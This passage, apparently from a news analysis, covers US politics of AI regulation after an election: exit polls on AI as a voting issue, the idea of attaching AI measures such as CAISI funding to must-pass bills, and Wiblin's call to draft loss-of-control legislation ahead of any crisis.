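It is less clear how much concern about loss of control influenced the election. In an NBC News exit poll, 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, MeriTalk reported. Some of these voters may have been worried mainly about their electricity bills.

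Democrats could make a veto harder by adding AI measures to bills that Congress must pass every year, such as the defense authorization act. Wiblin suggests funding CAISI this way. Trump would probably be more willing to accept extra money for testing than a power to shut down a company's models.

Ed Mills, who manages policy research at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could build enough support in Congress to overcome Trump's opposition. Wiblin thinks that many members know little about AI and that Congress might act in anger after a crisis, so he wants specialists to draft good legislation now. If members already had a bill that defined loss of control and named an agency, they would not have to settle those questions in the days after a disaster.
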